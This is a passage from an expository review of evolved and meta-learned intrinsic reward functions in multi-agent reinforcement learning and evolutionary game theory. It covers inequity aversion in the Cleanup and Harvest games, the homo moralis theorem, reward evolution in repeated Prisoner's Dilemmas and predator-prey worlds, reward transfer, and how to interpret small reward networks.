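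The strongest results came with α = 5 (being behind) and β = 0.05 (being ahead). These coefficients aren't comparable to the human averages of about 0.47 and 0.33, because the penalties apply again at every step until the total fades, so they don't necessarily mean that the agent is extremely envious and has almost no guilt. Suppose the total shrinks by 2.5% a step, the rate Wang and colleagues later used. An apple that puts an agent ahead of everyone adds 1 to its lead on this step, 0.975 on the next, and so on, for a sum of 40. With a β of 0.05, the agent loses 2 points in all (before discounting) for an apple worth 1. In a one-shot game that would be a β of 2, and Fehr and Schmidt thought even 1 very implausible. Hughes and colleagues tuned their coefficients to make groups cooperate, not to match people.

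The two penalties helped in different games. In Cleanup, five agents averse to being ahead settled into a pattern where two consistently did a lot of cleaning. An agent that has eaten more than the others keeps being penalized until they catch up, and it can help them do so sooner by cleaning, which makes more apples grow. Aversion to being behind did not help in Cleanup. In Harvest it helped much more than aversion to being ahead, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others when they took too much, which made the apples last longer, but the group lost a large part of the benefit to fines.

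The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. They concluded that inequity aversion works partly by penalizing the agent immediately for something that would hurt the group much later. Like the foraging bird's novelty reward, the penalty makes up for a learner's limits, whether or not it resembles a human motive.

Hughes and colleagues also put their agents in simplified versions of the dictator game. In one, an agent could press a button to send all its uneaten apples to another agent in a separate room. Selfish agents never pressed it, but agents averse to being ahead did, although they could only lose apples by doing so. So the hand-written reward led agents to give outside the two games in which it had solved a dilemma. Wang and colleagues report no such test of their evolved rewards.

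### A reward with fourteen numbers

Wang and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network and let evolution set its weights. The intrinsic reward of agent *i* is

$$u_i = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\right)$$

The input **f** is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own number always first. The network has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the five inputs by its own five weights from **W**, adds up the results, and adds a constant from **b**. ReLU means that the unit outputs this total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network then multiplies the two outputs by the two weights in **v** and adds them up. The agent learns from the sum of this number and its apple reward. Evolution can therefore adjust fourteen numbers: ten weights in **W**, two constants in **b** and two weights in **v**.

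The researchers tried two kinds of input. In the retrospective version, each player's number is a total of its recent rewards, with older rewards counting less, as in the hand-written formula. In the prospective version, it is the player's learned estimate of its future reward.

The hand-written reward also influenced the shape of the network. Wang and colleagues say that the two output weights correspond approximately to a combination of the two inequity-aversion coefficients. One hidden unit could compute how far the others' average exceeds the agent's own total, and the other could compute the reverse. With a negative output weight on each, the network would penalize both kinds of inequality. It could come close to the Fehr–Schmidt formula but not reproduce it exactly, because the formula compares the agent with each of the four others separately.

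### Who plays with whom, and what counts as success

The search kept a population of 50 agents and drew five at a time to play, with 500 games running in parallel. It scored each agent by apples collected minus points lost to the beam, averaged over many games. From time to time it replaced less successful agents with copies of more successful ones and made small random changes to their reward weights.

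Wang and colleagues varied who met whom and whose score decided which reward networks survived.

| Reward network | Partners | Score that selects the network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Random | – | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Matched by cooperativeness | – | Same as baseline | Same as baseline |
| One per agent | Random | The agent's own return | No better than baseline | Moderately better than baseline |
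| One per agent | Matched by cooperativeness | The agent's own return | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by all five players | Random | The group's total return | As high as with matching | As high as with matching |

The last two columns show the group's total return for networks with retrospective inputs. A Harvest score of 400 is roughly what a group gets if everyone picks as fast as possible until the apples run out. In Cleanup, the baseline agents never solved the problem of who would clean. They also inherited the policies of successful predecessors, so inherited policies alone cannot explain why the other groups cooperated.

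Separate reward networks fail in Cleanup when agents are matched with random partners, for a reason evolutionary theorists would expect. A mutation might give one agent a network that rewards it for others' gains, so it starts to clean. Apples grow only because of its cleaning, but the four other agents eat most of them. The cleaner's return is therefore lower than theirs, and the search copies their networks and drops the cleaner's.

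Matching fixes this by letting cooperators benefit from each other. After each game, the program ranked the agents and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup it ranked them by how many steps they had spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far their return fell below the average. Biologists call this a green beard, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers both a green beard and a habit of helping anyone else who has one. In nature, cheats can grow the beard without helping, but no agent could do that here because the program measured cooperativeness directly. Matching did nothing for agents without a reward network, so the agents needed the intrinsic reward too.

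The shared scheme keeps reward networks in a separate population. For each game, the program draws one network and installs it in all five players. Their policies still compete on individual return, but the reward network is scored on the whole group's return. Because all five players have the same network, a network that produces selfish behavior can no longer score well by exploiting players with more generous ones. If its players strip the field, the group total is low and so is the network's score. Shared networks did as well as the matched groups, and about as well as the agents with hand-written inequity aversion, and the scheme didn't need to measure cooperativeness.

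Wang and colleagues based the idea loosely on group selection, but they note that it does not fit the standard theory because policies keep moving between reward networks. They also suggest that a shared network could represent a cultural norm, which spreads when the groups that hold it do well. On that reading, the search resembles the spread of a custom more than the evolution of an innate drive, though the experiment fits either description.

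The prospective inputs gave worse and less stable results. An agent has to learn to predict its own future reward before the others can react to its predictions, so the network had little useful information early in training.

Summarizing this work later in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote that altruistic motivations did not evolve when fitness depended only on individual rewards. The matched groups are an exception. They cooperated even though selection was based on individual return, but this required a guarantee that cooperators would meet.

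### What the final weights looked like

Wang and colleagues looked at the weights of the shared retrospective networks, which had performed best. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights had evolved to nearly zero, so only one hidden unit affected the reward. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs. The constants in **b** showed a similar pattern. The first-layer weights in **W** were positive but otherwise seemed arbitrary.

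They concluded that the two games require different social preferences. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. Harvest may have required a more complex preference to keep others from taking too many apples.

Even if weights like these can be interpreted this way, the Cleanup reward is not inequity aversion. A single unit with positive weights on every player's reward cannot subtract one player's reward from another's. If its output weight is positive, as the interpretation requires, the intrinsic reward rises or stays the same whenever anyone eats, however far ahead that player already is. This is closer to the concern for total payoff that Charness and Rabin proposed as an alternative to inequity aversion.

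The Harvest network is harder to interpret because the signs of its two output weights, one positive and one negative, fit more than one explanation. Inequity aversion consists of two penalties, so its simplest version would have two negative output weights. The Harvest weights could still produce a comparison between players if the first-layer weights differed in the right way. They could also produce a reward that rises as the group eats more and falls once the group eats too fast, which would fit what Wang and colleagues suspected.

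Wang and colleagues explain the arbitrary first-layer weights by random matching. The player in the third position, for example, is a different agent in every game, so there is little selection pressure to give that position a particular weight. This makes sense for the four partners, but the first position always holds the agent's own reward. Selection could have given the first position a consistent weight relative to the others, which an inequity-averse network would have needed.

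Some evidence also suggests that Harvest doesn't require a complicated reward. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), agents simply exchanged shares of their rewards, and the researchers lowered the agents' self-interest step by step. In Commons Harvest, a version of the same game, every run had recovered its best performance by the time the self-interest level reached 0.29. Sharing also helped in Clean Up, where one agent became a full-time cleaner whose only reward was its share of the others' apples. The training differed from that of Wang and colleagues, so this doesn't refute their interpretation, but it suggests that the extra complexity may be an accident of their search rather than something the game requires. Wang and colleagues' error bars show the spread among agents in a population. Without a comparison across separate runs, it is hard to know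 whether another Harvest search would produce the same signs.

Other hand-written rewards also do well in these games. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a reward for other agents' gains with a reward for equality. In both games, they reported higher group returns and more equality than inequity-averse agents achieved.

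### What the design decided in advance

Wang and colleagues gave the network every agent's true rewards so they could study the effect of evolution separately from the quality of the signals. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) shows one way to do without this information. Each agent sees what the others observe and do, but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own reward, then uses what it learned to estimate another agent's reward from that agent's situation, much as a person might imagine being in someone else's place.

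In Clean Up with inequity aversion, these agents produced more than agents that could see the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, the agents that could see the true rewards produced more, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent. The method works best when all agents value the same things, as they do in these games. When they don't, an agent's estimate of what it would have felt in the other's place may differ from what the other feels. The results make the assumption of perfect information look less essential, but they don't show that evolution could work without it, because Mohamed and colleagues wrote the social preferences themselves.

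The network's only inputs were rewards, so it had no information about who had cleaned the river, fired the beam or been kind to whom in an earlier game. Gratitude and retaliation therefore could not have evolved in the reward, although an agent's policy could still respond to what other players did on the screen.

Human play suggests that it matters whether players know who contributed what. In a 2025 study by Hughes and colleagues, groups of five people played Clean Up. The groups did well when players could identify one another and track each person's contributions, and failed when everyone was anonymous. The researchers think earlier hand-written rewards, including the 2018 inequity aversion reward, are very unlikely to reproduce this difference because none depends on identifying individuals. The same reasoning applies to the evolved networks, whose inputs were not linked to lasting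 identities.

To reproduce the human pattern, the 2025 team wrote a new intrinsic reward that mainly penalises an agent for being seen to contribute less than its peers. Agents with this reward cooperated only when they were identifiable. They also took turns cleaning, as the human groups did, whereas the inequity-averse agents of 2018 had left most of the cleaning to two agents. The researchers do not claim that reputation is the only possible explanation for what people did.

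Selecting on the group's total return almost guaranteed that any successful network would serve the group, so the form of the evolved reward is more informative than the fact that it benefits others. How the apples were divided didn't affect the score. A group in which one agent always cleans while four others eat scores the same as a group that takes turns and collects the same number of apples. Wang and colleagues found high equality in Harvest with the retrospective shared networks, but generally lower equality in Cleanup, even when the group did well. If the search had scored groups by their poorest member, it might have found a different reward.

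### What has followed

Very little work has followed this up directly, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have evolved a neural network that turns other agents' payoffs into a social reward. Kanagawa and Doya come closest, but their search adjusts just four weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey, and seeing predators. Their agents can evolve to like seeing others, but not to like others' success.

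*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that searches for cooperative programs in these games instead of evolving neural policies. The designer chooses the measure of group welfare, and different measures produced different kinds of cooperation, including fixed roles for each player. This supports the suspicion that the score Wang and colleagues used shaped what they found, though programs may respond differently from reward functions to a change of score.

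*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues more generally that agents with their own interests at stake will develop social mechanisms, but not specifically human ones. It also objects to the common practice of starting every episode afresh, because this removes the pressure that creates social structure. Wang and colleagues drew new players for every game, so an agent had no partner to stay loyal to and no reputation to protect from one game to the next.

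## How much does an evolved reward depend on its environment?

The reward networks Wang and colleagues evolved in Cleanup looked different from those in Harvest, although the agents and the search were the same. Evolutionary theory gives good reason to expect this. Economists and biologists have worked out which preferences evolution would favour in simple games, and these preferences depend on who meets whom, for how long, and what they can find out about each other.

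### When it pays to care about others

These models have the same two levels as the searches described so far, with a utility function in place of the reward function and the game's payoffs as fitness. But the individuals play their best response from the start instead of learning by trial and error. So if they evolve a preference for something besides their own payoff, it must raise their fitness because of how others behave, not because it makes up for poor learning, as the foraging bird's taste for novelty did.

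A preference can benefit the person who has it if other people know about it. For example, the woman from the ultimatum game refuses any offer below $2.50. A selfish proposer who knows this will offer her about $2.50, but will offer only a cent to someone known to accept anything. She earns more than that person without having to refuse an offer. If proposers can't tell the two responders apart, they make both the same offer, and she loses money whenever she turns one down.

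Earlier theorists had reached this result in general form, as Alger and Weibull (2012) recount in *Homo Moralis*. When individuals know each other's preferences, evolution usually favours something other than pure self-interest, which could be altruism, inequity aversion or spite. It favours self-interest when preferences are private and partners meet at random.

Most animals cannot inspect each other's preferences, but they can often infer them. Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, note that repeated play makes this possible, because partners who keep meeting learn how the other responds. They add that regard for others also evolves more easily among relatives. Interaction among relatives is one case of assortative matching, in which individuals with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance. Neighbours, schoolmates and members of the same religion may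 also be more alike than strangers.

### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull asked what evolves when preferences are private but matching is assortative. They put almost no restriction on which preferences could compete. The winner was a utility function that few people would have thought to write down:

$$u_\kappa(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here *x* is the individual's own action, *y* is the partner's, and π(*x*, *y*) is the individual's payoff. The second term is the payoff the individual would get if the partner also did *x*. Alger and Weibull call someone with this utility *homo moralis* and κ the degree of morality. The individual is selfish at κ = 0, and at κ = 1 does whatever would give the highest payoff if everyone did it, which resembles Kant's rule of acting only as one could want everybody to act.

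They prove that the stable κ equals the index of assortativity, σ, which is the probability that a rare mutant meets another carrier of the same mutation. Suppose a few mutants play *x* in a population that plays *y*. Each mutant meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is (1 − σ)π(*x*, *y*) + σπ(*x*, *x*). This is the *homo moralis* formula with κ = σ. If residents already maximize it, a mutant can't earn more by playing a different action.

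*Homo moralis* often behaves like an altruist who adds κ times the partner's payoff to their own. If cooperating costs *c* and gives the partner *b*, both cooperate whenever κ*b* is greater than *c*. They behave differently in other games. Suppose two people share a kitchen. A clean kitchen is worth 3 to each of them, cleaning costs 2, and a second person cleaning adds nothing. One is already cleaning, and the other decides whether to join in.

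| Motive of the second person | Value of cleaning too | Value of resting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 1 | 3 | Rest |
| Altruism, with half weight on the other's payoff | 1.5 | 3.5 | Rest |
| Inequity aversion, with the average human β of 0.331 | 1 | 2.34 | Rest |
| *Homo moralis*, with κ = 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | Clean |

The altruist rests because a second cleaner wouldn't help anyone. The inequity-averse person feels some guilt about being ahead, but not enough to give up 2 points. *Homo moralis* cleans because the kitchen would stay dirty if both rested. The other person's payoff doesn't appear in its formula.

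This matters for identifying drives from behaviour. Alger and Weibull note that *homo moralis* gives money away in dictator games and may refuse low offers in ultimatum games, choices that economists usually cite as signs of altruism or inequity aversion. It also matters for what a search can find. The networks in Cleanup and Harvest received only the payoffs each player had earned, so they could not have computed what a player would earn if everyone acted alike, even though matching was fully assortative in the shared scheme, where all five players had the same network.

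Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen have criticized the theorem. As they restate it in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, it also implies that preferences leading to different behaviour are unstable. Their earlier paper, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, gave a counterexample and a repair. They also showed that the result fails if players can randomize or coordinate on different roles, such as one cleaning while the other rests. If players can randomize, any stable preference produces the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Agents in Cleanup did divide the work unequally, so the objection is relevant to the kind of game the searches use.

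*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* challenges the assumption that individuals always act by maximizing a utility. If evolution can also select strategies that don't maximize a utility, the case for other-regarding preferences weakens, although the effort needed to learn and carry out a complicated strategy may matter too.

### Rewards for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

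Dridi and Akçay replaced the perfectly rational individuals with reinforcement learners. Two agents meet at random and play 150 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each round, an agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its own payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by a larger amount, *b*. Evolution sets four rewards, one for each outcome of a round, and the agent learns from these instead of from its payoffs.

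After each round, the agent adds the reward, scaled by a shrinking learning rate, to the value of the action it took. It then tends to choose the action with the higher value. Since a positive reward strengthens the action that produced it, a pair can settle permanently on an outcome only if both agents have a positive reward for it. The signs of the four rewards therefore largely determine what a pair can learn, and there are sixteen possible combinations of signs.

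In simulations that let all four numbers evolve freely, six of the sixteen combinations each accounted for more than 10% of the time. The table also includes the purely other-regarding combination for comparison.

| Type | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid Sucker's Payoff | + | − | + | + |
| Selfish | − | − | + | + |
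| Manipulator | + | − | + | − |
| Matcher | + | − | − | + |
| Pareto | + | − | − | − |
| Anti-Cooperation | − | + | + | + |
| Other-regard (not among the six) | + | + | − | − |

Four of the six successful types reward mutual cooperation and punish being the only one to cooperate. Such agents can learn to cooperate with a cooperator and to stop cooperating with an exploiter, much like the tit-for-tat strategy of copying the partner's last move, but without remembering that move. They may also have no regard for the partner, because the agent itself gains *b* − *c* from mutual cooperation. Dridi and Akçay acknowledge that one could read these rewards as a fairly accurate record of how mutual cooperation affects the agent's own fitness.

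A purely other-regarding reward does badly. A separate analysis compared four types: Other-regard, Selfish, Manipulator and a payoff-like type, whose rewards had the same signs as its payoffs. Each of the other three could invade a population of Other-regard agents. Other-regard survived only in mixtures that included the payoff-like type.

The most successful type depends on the ratio of *b* to *c*. When the ratio is low, Avoid Sucker's Payoff dominates. As it rises, Manipulator, Matcher and Pareto invade Avoid Sucker's Payoff more often, and the population cooperates more. Selfish prevails 15% to 20% of the time at every ratio, and it becomes the most common type at high ratios because Avoid Sucker's Payoff has declined.

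The number of rounds matters too. With 50 rounds the results hardly change, but with only 10, Selfish is the most common type at every ratio, because the conditional types don't have enough time to discover that they are playing against a defector.

On average, the evolved agents find mutual defection more rewarding than any other outcome, although its payoff is zero, the third highest of the four. Together with the penalty for cooperating alone, this reward makes an agent learn to defect against a Selfish partner, so Selfish agents can't invade. The high reward for mutual defection makes sense only in an environment that contains exploiters, and someone who saw only the four average rewards might conclude that the agents enjoy a ruined partnership.

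### Regard for others without more mutual cooperation

In a further set of simulations, Dridi and Akçay built the reward from payoffs, which let them ask directly about regard for others. With *a*, *m* and *g* standing for the three inherited coefficients, the reward is

$$u_i = \pi_i + a\,\pi_j + m\,(\pi_i + c + k)(\pi_j + c + k) + g\,|\pi_i - \pi_j|$$

The agent earns π*ᵢ* and its partner earns π*ⱼ*. The coefficient *a* measures additive regard, which is how much the agent values its partner's payoff regardless of its own. The coefficient *m* measures multiplicative regard, which makes the agent value its partner's payoff more when it also does well itself. A negative *g* means the agent dislikes inequality in either direction. The constants in the brackets keep both factors positive, and each coefficient can range from −1 to 1.

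| Coefficient | Low benefit-to-cost ratio | High benefit-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Additive regard (*a*) | Negative | Negative, but closer to zero |
| Multiplicative regard (*m*) | About 0 | About 0.5, after a sudden rise |
| Inequality (*g*) | Negative | Negative, but closer to zero |

So where cooperation yields little reward, evolution produces a dislike of inequality. Calling this inequity aversion would be misleading, because the same agents also dislike their partner earning anything, and the two coefficients interact. If *a* (the weight on the partner's earnings) and *g* (the weight on inequality) are both −0.5, each extra point for the partner lowers the agent's reward by a full point when the agent is behind. When the agent is ahead, the partner's gain subtracts half a point through *a* and adds half a point through *g*, so the agent is indifferent to the partner catching up.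 These values therefore reproduce the envy in Fehr and Schmidt's formula but not the guilt.

At high ratios the agents value their partner's success, but mutual cooperation does not become more common. Instead, mutual defection becomes rarer, and pairs in which one agent cooperates while the other defects take its place. An example with *b* = 5, *c* = 1, *k* = 2, *m* = 0.5 and, for simplicity, the other two coefficients at zero shows how this can happen.

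| Outcome | Agent's payoff | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 28.5 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 5 | 13 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | −1 | 7 |
| Both defect | 0 | 4.5 |

Mutual cooperation is by far the most rewarding outcome, and mutual defection is the least. But all four rewards are positive, and this learner strengthens any action that brings a positive reward. If one agent happens to cooperate early on while its partner defects, the cooperator gets 7 each time and the defector gets 13, so each becomes more likely to repeat its action. Both agents end up repeating these actions, although mutual cooperation would give both a higher reward.

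The outcome depends on the learner as much as on the reward. If each agent tracked the average reward from each action, cooperating would have the higher average whatever the partner did (28.5 against 13, or 7 against 4.5), so two such agents would end up cooperating. The same generous reward function would then look successful instead of easily exploited.

The way the researchers wrote the reward also mattered. The formula with three coefficients can in principle produce the same sixteen combinations of signs as four free numbers. At high ratios, however, the free numbers most often evolved to be Selfish, while the formula most often produced four positive rewards. The game, the learner and the fitness measure were the same, but the two versions differed in how easily mutation could reach each combination.

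### Prey that like company, and prey that don't

Kanagawa and Doya moved from a game with four outcomes to a simulated physical world. Circular prey look for food in a walled square, and larger circular predators hunt them. The reward for each agent at each step is

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\frac{\lVert f\rVert}{F} + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\max_k s^k_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\max_k s^k_{\text{pred}}$$

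Here *n* is the number of items eaten and ‖*f*‖/*F* is how hard the agent pushes itself along, as a fraction of the maximum. The agent's 32 distance sensors cover a 120-degree arc in front of it. Each sensor reads 1 when it touches something and 0 when nothing is in range, and the reward uses only the highest reading for prey and the highest for predators. Evolution sets the four weights *w*.

The social part of a prey agent's reward is *w*_prey, which rewards or penalizes closeness to the nearest prey in view. Since the reward has no input for identity, even a large positive weight could only be a drive for company, not attachment. A prey agent with a negative *w*_pred can also end the penalty by turning its back on the predator. Byrnes raised the same problem about people, who might learn to shut their eyes to spiders.

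Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times in the standard environment, from different random starting points. The prey evolved a positive reward for eating in every run and for being near other prey in most runs. The reward for being near predators was mostly negative in three runs, which fits the name "fear", but mostly positive in the other two. The prey in those two runs also had strongly positive rewards for being near each other, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that staying in groups for safety may have replaced avoiding predators individually.

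About halfway through one of the runs in which fear dominated, the prey had split into two lineages. One mostly had a positive reward for predators and lived in larger groups. The other had negative rewards for both predators and prey, spent more time alone, and turned away more strongly when a predator came close. The lineages lived side by side for millions of steps before the solitary one became more numerous. The other four runs also contained both prey with a positive reward for seeing predators and prey with a negative one.

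So even one environment can support two lineages with opposite social rewards at once, and an average over the whole population would describe neither. Kanagawa and Doya think doing the opposite of the majority may itself be an advantage. The theory of preference evolution allows for this, since a preference's success can depend on which other preferences are present.

They then changed the environment and let evolution start again.

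| Environment | Prey's reward for nearby predators | Prey's reward for nearby prey |
|---|---|---|
| Predators with larger mouths | More negative | More positive |
| Less food than standard | Little change | More often negative |
| More food than standard | Mostly positive | Less often negative |

When predators had larger mouths, which made them better hunters, fear and company both became more important relative to food. When food was scarce, company became less important relative to food, presumably because neighbours compete for the same food. Scarcity had little effect on fear, which Kanagawa and Doya attribute to a fall in the average number of predators from about 23 to 18. Both changes make life harder for prey, so harsher conditions do not always favour a social reward.

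The predators also evolved unexpected rewards. When they had the largest mouths, many evolved a negative reward for eating. Predators that hunt too well can wipe out their food supply, and in one excluded run, predators with high rewards for eating and for seeing prey died out after the prey population collapsed. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a dislike of eating may keep hunting at a sustainable level, a function that would be hard to guess from the reward weight alone.

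### A reward for falling into pits

Kanagawa and Doya also tested whether fear evolves in response to any danger. They removed the predators and added fixed pitfalls that take 10 units of energy from any agent that touches them. This is a serious loss, since prey in the standard environment need 20 to 30 units to reproduce.

The agents evolved a positive reward for nearby pitfalls in all five reported runs. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that food explains this. In a snapshot of one run, much of the remaining food lay around the pitfalls, and many agents in that run died close to them. An agent attracted to pitfalls risks injury but finds more to eat. Productive foragers could withstand the injuries, and some survived three or four collisions.

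The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by keeping food away from the pitfalls. If it is right, the weight evolved because pitfalls are a visible sign of food, and it has little to do with a taste for danger. An agent could also learn this from experience, but every newborn starts with a blank policy, so an inherited reward for approaching pitfalls saves it some time. The weight resembles the reward Singh and colleagues found for half-open boxes, which got agents to practise before there was anything to eat.

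The agents in this environment also evolved a consistently negative reward for being near each other. That fits the idea that prey like company because it protects them from predators, since without predators only competition for food remains. But the environments differed in several ways at once. Pitfalls don't move, multiply or necessarily kill, and they change where the food is. Kanagawa and Doya list most of these differences, and any of them might explain why fear didn't evolve.

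### How much of the difference is chance?

When two runs in the same environment evolve opposite rewards, both rewards might work well, or selection might barely act on the reward's weight. Kanagawa and Doya (2024) had encountered this problem in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, which used a simpler world without predators and evolved only the rewards for food and movement. They expected agents to like food and dislike movement, which uses energy.

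The reward for food was almost always positive in all five runs. The reward for movement was strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in the other three. The researchers guess that a strong reward for moving helps newborns, who haven't yet eaten and would otherwise have little to learn from, but hinders experienced foragers.

The rewards that evolved depended on the layout of the food. When the food kept shifting from one corner to another, the movement reward was mostly negative in all five runs. When the world was small and food plentiful, the food reward stayed small and the movement reward showed no clear tendency. When food was always concentrated in the centre, almost nothing evolved. Agents in these easy worlds survived whatever their rewards were, so selection had little effect on the rewards. Likewise, if a social reward doesn't evolve, it may be only because the agents'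 lives were too easy for it to matter.

That study also simulated mutation without selection. The weights stay near zero at first and then spread out widely in both directions, because mutations are occasionally very large. The predator study needs a similar baseline but doesn't report one. Its prey went through roughly 500 generations, and a rough calculation from the published mutation settings suggests that chance alone would typically move a weight by about 15 in either direction over that time. Many of the prey in the run with two lineages had predator weights between −40 and 0, so the size of such a weight is weak evidence that selection favoured it. The three-to-two split between runs is also weak evidence, since five coin tosses would often split the same way.

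Agreement between runs is better evidence, but five runs with two equally likely outcomes would still all agree by chance about one time in sixteen. The comparisons between environments also rest on about five runs each. Their plots combine thousands of agents, but agents from the same run share ancestors, so they aren't independent cases. The comparisons also leave out runs that ended in extinction. With extra food, only 5 of 13 runs survived long enough to be included, so the mostly positive reward for predators describes only that minority of populations.

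### What carries over to a new setting

In all these experiments, evolution started over in each new environment. Another way to measure dependence is to hold a finished reward function fixed and change something around it. Zheng and colleagues did this with rewards learned by meta-gradients in a small grid world with three objects.

Each agent in this world lives through many short episodes. Object A is worth between −1 and 1, object B between −0.5 and 0, and object C between 0 and 0.5. The values stay fixed during an agent's life but differ between agents. The reward network receives the agent's whole history as input. It learned to reward the agent for trying A and C, and then for returning to whichever turned out better. It penalized visits to B throughout.

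Zheng and colleagues then used the finished reward network to train new agents. They swapped left with right and up with down for some agents, gave others four diagonal moves, and trained a third group with Q-learning, a different algorithm from the one used to develop the reward. The network helped all of them learn. Two methods that passed on a policy instead of a reward did poorly when the moves were swapped, because the inherited policy kept choosing moves that had been correct before the swap. With the original moves, though, one of those methods learned faster than the agents that started from scratch with the learned reward.

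Zheng and colleagues explain this by saying that a reward captures what to do, while a policy captures how to do it. Their network responds to where the agent ends up, regardless of which action took it there. This transfer to a new body and a new learner seems to conflict with the Prisoner's Dilemma example, where a different learning rule would turn exploited agents into cooperators. But whether a reward transfers between two learners depends on the learners. Both of Zheng and colleagues' learners could learn to prefer the action with the higher return, whereas Dridi and Akçay's learner could get stuck on any action with a positive reward.

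The world stayed the same in these transfer tests. Object B was never worth visiting, and the network's penalty for B would mislead an agent in a world where B was valuable. Other experiments in the study show how closely a learned reward can fit its environment. In one, each life had a single hidden goal, and the network stopped rewarding exploration as soon as the agent found it. In another, the values of A and C switched every 250 episodes. The network began to penalize the agent's favourite choice a few episodes before the switch, which made the agent less committed and quicker to adapt. In a world that switched at other times, this penalty would presumably come at the wrong time.

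In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) tested a learned reward on new versions of a task. They trained a reward network for a simulated robot arm, then used it to teach arms that started with random policies and had only 4,000 steps to learn. The task was to reach a point, close a door or press a button, each in its own experiment. Each experiment used 50 versions of the task to develop the reward and another 50 to test it. The arms succeeded as often on the new versions as on the old ones. They also learned better than arms trained with a detailed hand-written reward, although the learned network received information only about whether the arm had succeeded.

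A fourth experiment used a network developed on ten kinds of task and tested it on five others, such as opening a drawer or pulling a lever. The arms still improved, but they succeeded much less often than on the original ten. So these rewards carried over well to a door in a new position but only partly to a new kind of task.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's moves or learning algorithm (Zheng and colleagues) | The world and its range of object values | The reward still helped |
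| The position of the goal or object (Pappalardo and colleagues) | The kind of task | No loss of success |
| The kind of task (Pappalardo and colleagues) | The robot arm and its learning algorithm | Some learning, with much lower success |

None of these transfer tests included a second agent, so they give no direct evidence about social rewards. A social reward faces a further difficulty because its environment includes other agents, whose behaviour, unlike a door's, changes with their own rewards. A prey agent that evolved among large-mouthed predators would probably still like company if it were moved to the world with pitfalls, where evolution produced a dislike of company in every reported run.

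## Can a learned reward network be read?

Predicting the effects of an evolved reward in a new setting requires knowing what it computes. The reward for Kanagawa and Doya's prey is easy to interpret because it is a sum of four labelled terms. The reward networks that Wang and colleagues evolved contain only fourteen numbers, but these are harder to interpret than their small number suggests.

### A network with two hidden units

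Take a smaller network of the same kind, for a game with two players. Its inputs are the agent's own recent total, *m*, and the other player's recent total, *o*. It has two hidden units, A and B, which output 0 whenever their weighted sum is negative. Here are two ways to set the weights, with unit A written first:

$$u_{\text{cap}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(m+o) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2m+2o-20)$$

$$u_{\text{comparison}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2m+o) - \mathrm{ReLU}(m+2o)$$

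The rewards in the two versions behave quite differently, even though in both versions every first-layer weight is positive and the output weights have opposite signs, as in the Harvest network.

| Agent's total, other's total | Reward from the cap | Reward from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 6, 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 2, 6 | 8 | −4 |
| 8, 8 | 4 | 0 |

The cap rewards what the pair eats, no matter who eats it, up to a total of 10, and the reward falls if they eat more. The comparison simplifies to *m* − *o*, so it rewards the agent for being ahead. Unit A in the comparison has a positive weight on the other player's total, which could be mistaken for generosity, but the reward falls whenever the other player gains.

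The sizes of the weights can also be misleading. If we multiply everything inside unit B of the cap by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the unit becomes −0.1 × ReLU(20*m* + 20*o* − 200). Multiplying the inside of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by that number, so the reward is the same for every input, but the output weight now looks negligible. A unit with an output weight near zero, like the one in the Cleanup network, can therefore still matter if its input weights are large enough to compensate.

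Some weights have no effect. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(*m* + *o* − 500) and has an output weight of −50. If the two totals never add up to more than 500, the unit never fires, even though it looks like a harsh penalty for overeating. Selection can't act on its weights, so they drift. They might still matter if the agents moved to a world with more food.

The full set of weights determines what the network computes. Each unit is either active or inactive, so there are at most four cases, and in each case the reward is a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights can also rule out some interpretations. For example, if a reward function penalizes inequality in both directions, moving a point either way between equal players lowers the reward, which requires a kink at equality. A unit produces a kink where its weighted sum crosses zero. If its weights on both players are positive, this happens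 at only one level of equal totals. At any other level, if moving a point one way lowers the reward, moving it the other way raises it. So if all the first-layer weights in the Harvest network are positive, the network cannot represent an aversion to both kinds of inequality.

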